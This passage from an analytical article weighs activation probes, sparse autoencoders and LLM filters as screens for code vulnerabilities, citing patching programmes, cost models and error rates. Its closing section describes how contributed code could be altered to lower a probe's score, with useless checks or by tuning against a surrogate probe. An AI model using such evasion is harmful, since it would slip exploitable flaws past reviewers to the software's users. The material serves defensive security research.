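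The slow step now comes after a vulnerability is reported. Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked for fewer reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic withheld details. Anthropic's explanation is that most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period and that maintainers were overloaded. Some outside evidence points to a real increase in discoveries. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that high and critical CVEs from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

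OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar programme with the security firm Trail of Bits. One of its pipelines extracts a pattern from an old CVE and searches other code for the same mistake. Separate judging agents then remove duplicates and likely false positives. Engineers review the rest by hand, which OpenAI calls essential because the models still produce many false positives. On the Linux kernel, OpenAI's model flagged hundreds of possible issues and generated working exploits for some, including 24 that give an ordinary user higher privileges.

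The same programme found two critical flaws in PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began its audit on July 30 and identified an exploitable vulnerability on August 11. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. They released patches on October 21. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz also used AI to study the failures, refine exploits and test patches.

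A probe or SAE that scores each function separately would have little chance of detecting the cause of the PHP flaws, which lies in how two pieces of code interact. When PHP runs out of memory, its error handler jumps out of whatever function is running, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains. If that function is halfway through building an array, the cleanup code later treats the unfinished array as complete. The function that builds the array and the cleanup code may each look correct on their own.

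These audits can also take hours of computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that in July, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber had up to four agents search the WordPress source code for at least six hours. The agents found a way for anonymous visitors to run code on a standard installation. A score that takes little compute and directs agents to the right code could shorten such searches, so it could be valuable even if its results are too inaccurate to send to maintainers.

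### Choosing what to read first

An audit team with a limited budget can rank functions by score and review the highest-scoring ones first. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, SAGE's published error rates imply that its top 100 functions would include about 11 of the 22 vulnerable ones. By the same calculation, the top 100 from Shan and colleagues' linear probe would include about 10, while a random selection of 100 would include two. The difference between SAGE and the probe is well within the error of the estimate, so the team would have little reason to train an SAE for this purpose.

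Sorting by length might do nearly as well. In PrimeVul's training data, Bian and colleagues found that 9.4% of the longest functions are vulnerable. If the 100 longest functions in the audit had the same rate, about nine of them would be vulnerable, and selecting those 100 functions would not require a language model. Long functions take longer to read, so a fair test would compare the vulnerabilities found per hour of reading or per dollar of agent time.

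The other alternative to a latent-based detector is the 1-to-5 rating that Carlini and colleagues' agents already use. It needs one short answer per file, works through an API and can take into account the file's purpose. Nobody appears to have tested whether a probe or a set of latents would rank the files better than this rating does.

Neither kind of score measures severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model's severity rating was wrong for 14 of 27 findings, and too high for 13 of those 14. Severity depends on how people deploy a program and what an attacker must already control, and a probe trained on code labeled vulnerable or safe does not learn about either factor.

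### Comparing a change with the code it replaces

Melo and colleagues suggest using their direction in code review. It ranks 87 to 88% of C pairs correctly. An alarm would mean the new version of a function scores as riskier than the old one.

Flagging every change that raises the direction's score would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes introduce a vulnerability. At a ranking accuracy of 87%, the direction would flag about nine of them. If half of the 990 harmless changes also raise the score, it would flag those 495 too. A team could instead flag only large increases, but Melo and colleagues do not report how much vulnerable and harmless edits change the score.

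The figure of nine is also optimistic, because the 87% comes from security fixes and the direction may respond mainly to added checks. Reviewers could still use the score to find deleted checks, though a simple search for removed `if` statements would be an obvious baseline.

### Sending functions on to an agent

Lbath and Amini plan to use REVA as a first stage. It would score each new function a coding agent writes and send only high-risk functions to a slower detector, or to a system that tries to prove the vulnerability. Al Atiiq and colleagues propose, but have not built, a similar cascade in which a small part of the language model runs first and a larger part runs only on suspicious code.

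Let s be the cost of screening a function, a the cost of the agent and f the share of functions that the screen flags. The average cost per function is then

s + f · a.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA costs $1.30 per 1,000 functions and VulTriage costs $13.30. REVA would flag about 40% of the functions in the audit, so running VulTriage only on those would bring the total to $6.70. The team would spend $6.60 less than running VulTriage on every function, but REVA would miss nine of the 22 vulnerable functions, and VulTriage would never check them.

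Screening makes more sense when the second stage is expensive and the budget is fixed. If a team has budget for 40 agent runs, random selection would send the agent about one vulnerable function, while SAGE's alarms would send it seven. With 404 runs, random selection would send nine and REVA would send 13. Lbath and Amini use the same standard for their planned system, which has to find more vulnerabilities than the agent alone for a given number of escalations.

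### Language models as filters for static analyzers

The main alternative to an activation score is to have a language model check a static analyzer's alarms. Liu and Gao describe industrial systems that do this and remove most false positives while keeping recall high. General-purpose coding agents can also filter out most false alarms, but they may discard real vulnerabilities too. In another design, the language model writes taint rules for the project and the analyzer applies them. These rules could add a sink missing from the analyzer's list, such as `run_sql`.

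*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a way to avoid discarding real bugs. Its system, EVIDENT, started from 200 warnings that two static analyzers had raised on Android kernel drivers. Forty were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. EVIDENT works in two steps:

1. The language model reconstructs the surrounding code and conditions that the analysis needs.
2. A program analysis tool checks whether the reported error can occur under those conditions. EVIDENT removes the warning only if the tool rules the error out.

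Across four language models, EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 false alarms and no real bugs. With GPT-5.5, a reviewer would receive 98 warnings, 40 of them real. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher because it removed more false alarms. But it also discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs, which makes this approach worse for a security audit.

About 41% of EVIDENT's remaining warnings are correct, compared with about 18% of SAGE's alarms and 3% of REVA's in the audit of 1,000 functions. Each EVIDENT warning also keeps the analyzer's rule and location. The comparison is uneven because 20% of the warnings were real before any filtering. EVIDENT can't recover a bug that the analyzers never reported. An activation score covers every function, so it might be most useful on code where analyzers raise no alarm, but none of the studies measures how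 many vulnerabilities a probe finds there.

### Weights, thresholds and evasion

A probe or SAE needs the model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide through their APIs. Those companies could run such detectors themselves, but other teams have to use open models. Lbath and Amini used three open models from 2026, while the Java study and SAGE used models from 2024 or earlier.

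Training a new SAE can take only hours: SAGE took 2.6 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Interpreting the SAE would take more work, because each new one has its own latents. A team that changed its language model would have to describe the new latents and test the descriptions again.

Thresholds may not carry over from one project to another. Suppose one project's coding style raises all of SAGE's scores by half a standard deviation. Under the same normal approximation, false alarms in the audit would rise from 33 to about 90, and SAGE would catch 11 vulnerabilities instead of 7. If the style lowered all scores by the same amount, false alarms would fall to 10, but SAGE would catch only 4 vulnerabilities. Lbath and Amini plan to learn a threshold that depends on the project and the function. A team could also review a fixed number of the highest-scoring functions in each project.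 This requires no threshold, but safe projects would get as much review as dangerous ones.

Attackers who contribute code to a project could try to lower the code's score. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that they might add irrelevant safety checks, though they did not test this. For example, an attacker could add `if (len == 0) return;` before the copy in `set_name`, but a `len` of 200 would still overflow the field. Even harmless comments changed the rankings of the fine-tuned classifiers that Bian and colleagues tested, so such edits could plausibly affect a probe.

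If the detector runs on an open model, an attacker can train a similar probe and revise the code until the code scores low. Keeping the original probe secret would make the attack less precise but would not prevent it. An agent that runs the function with a `len` of 200 would be harder to fool this way, because the useless check does not stop the overflow.
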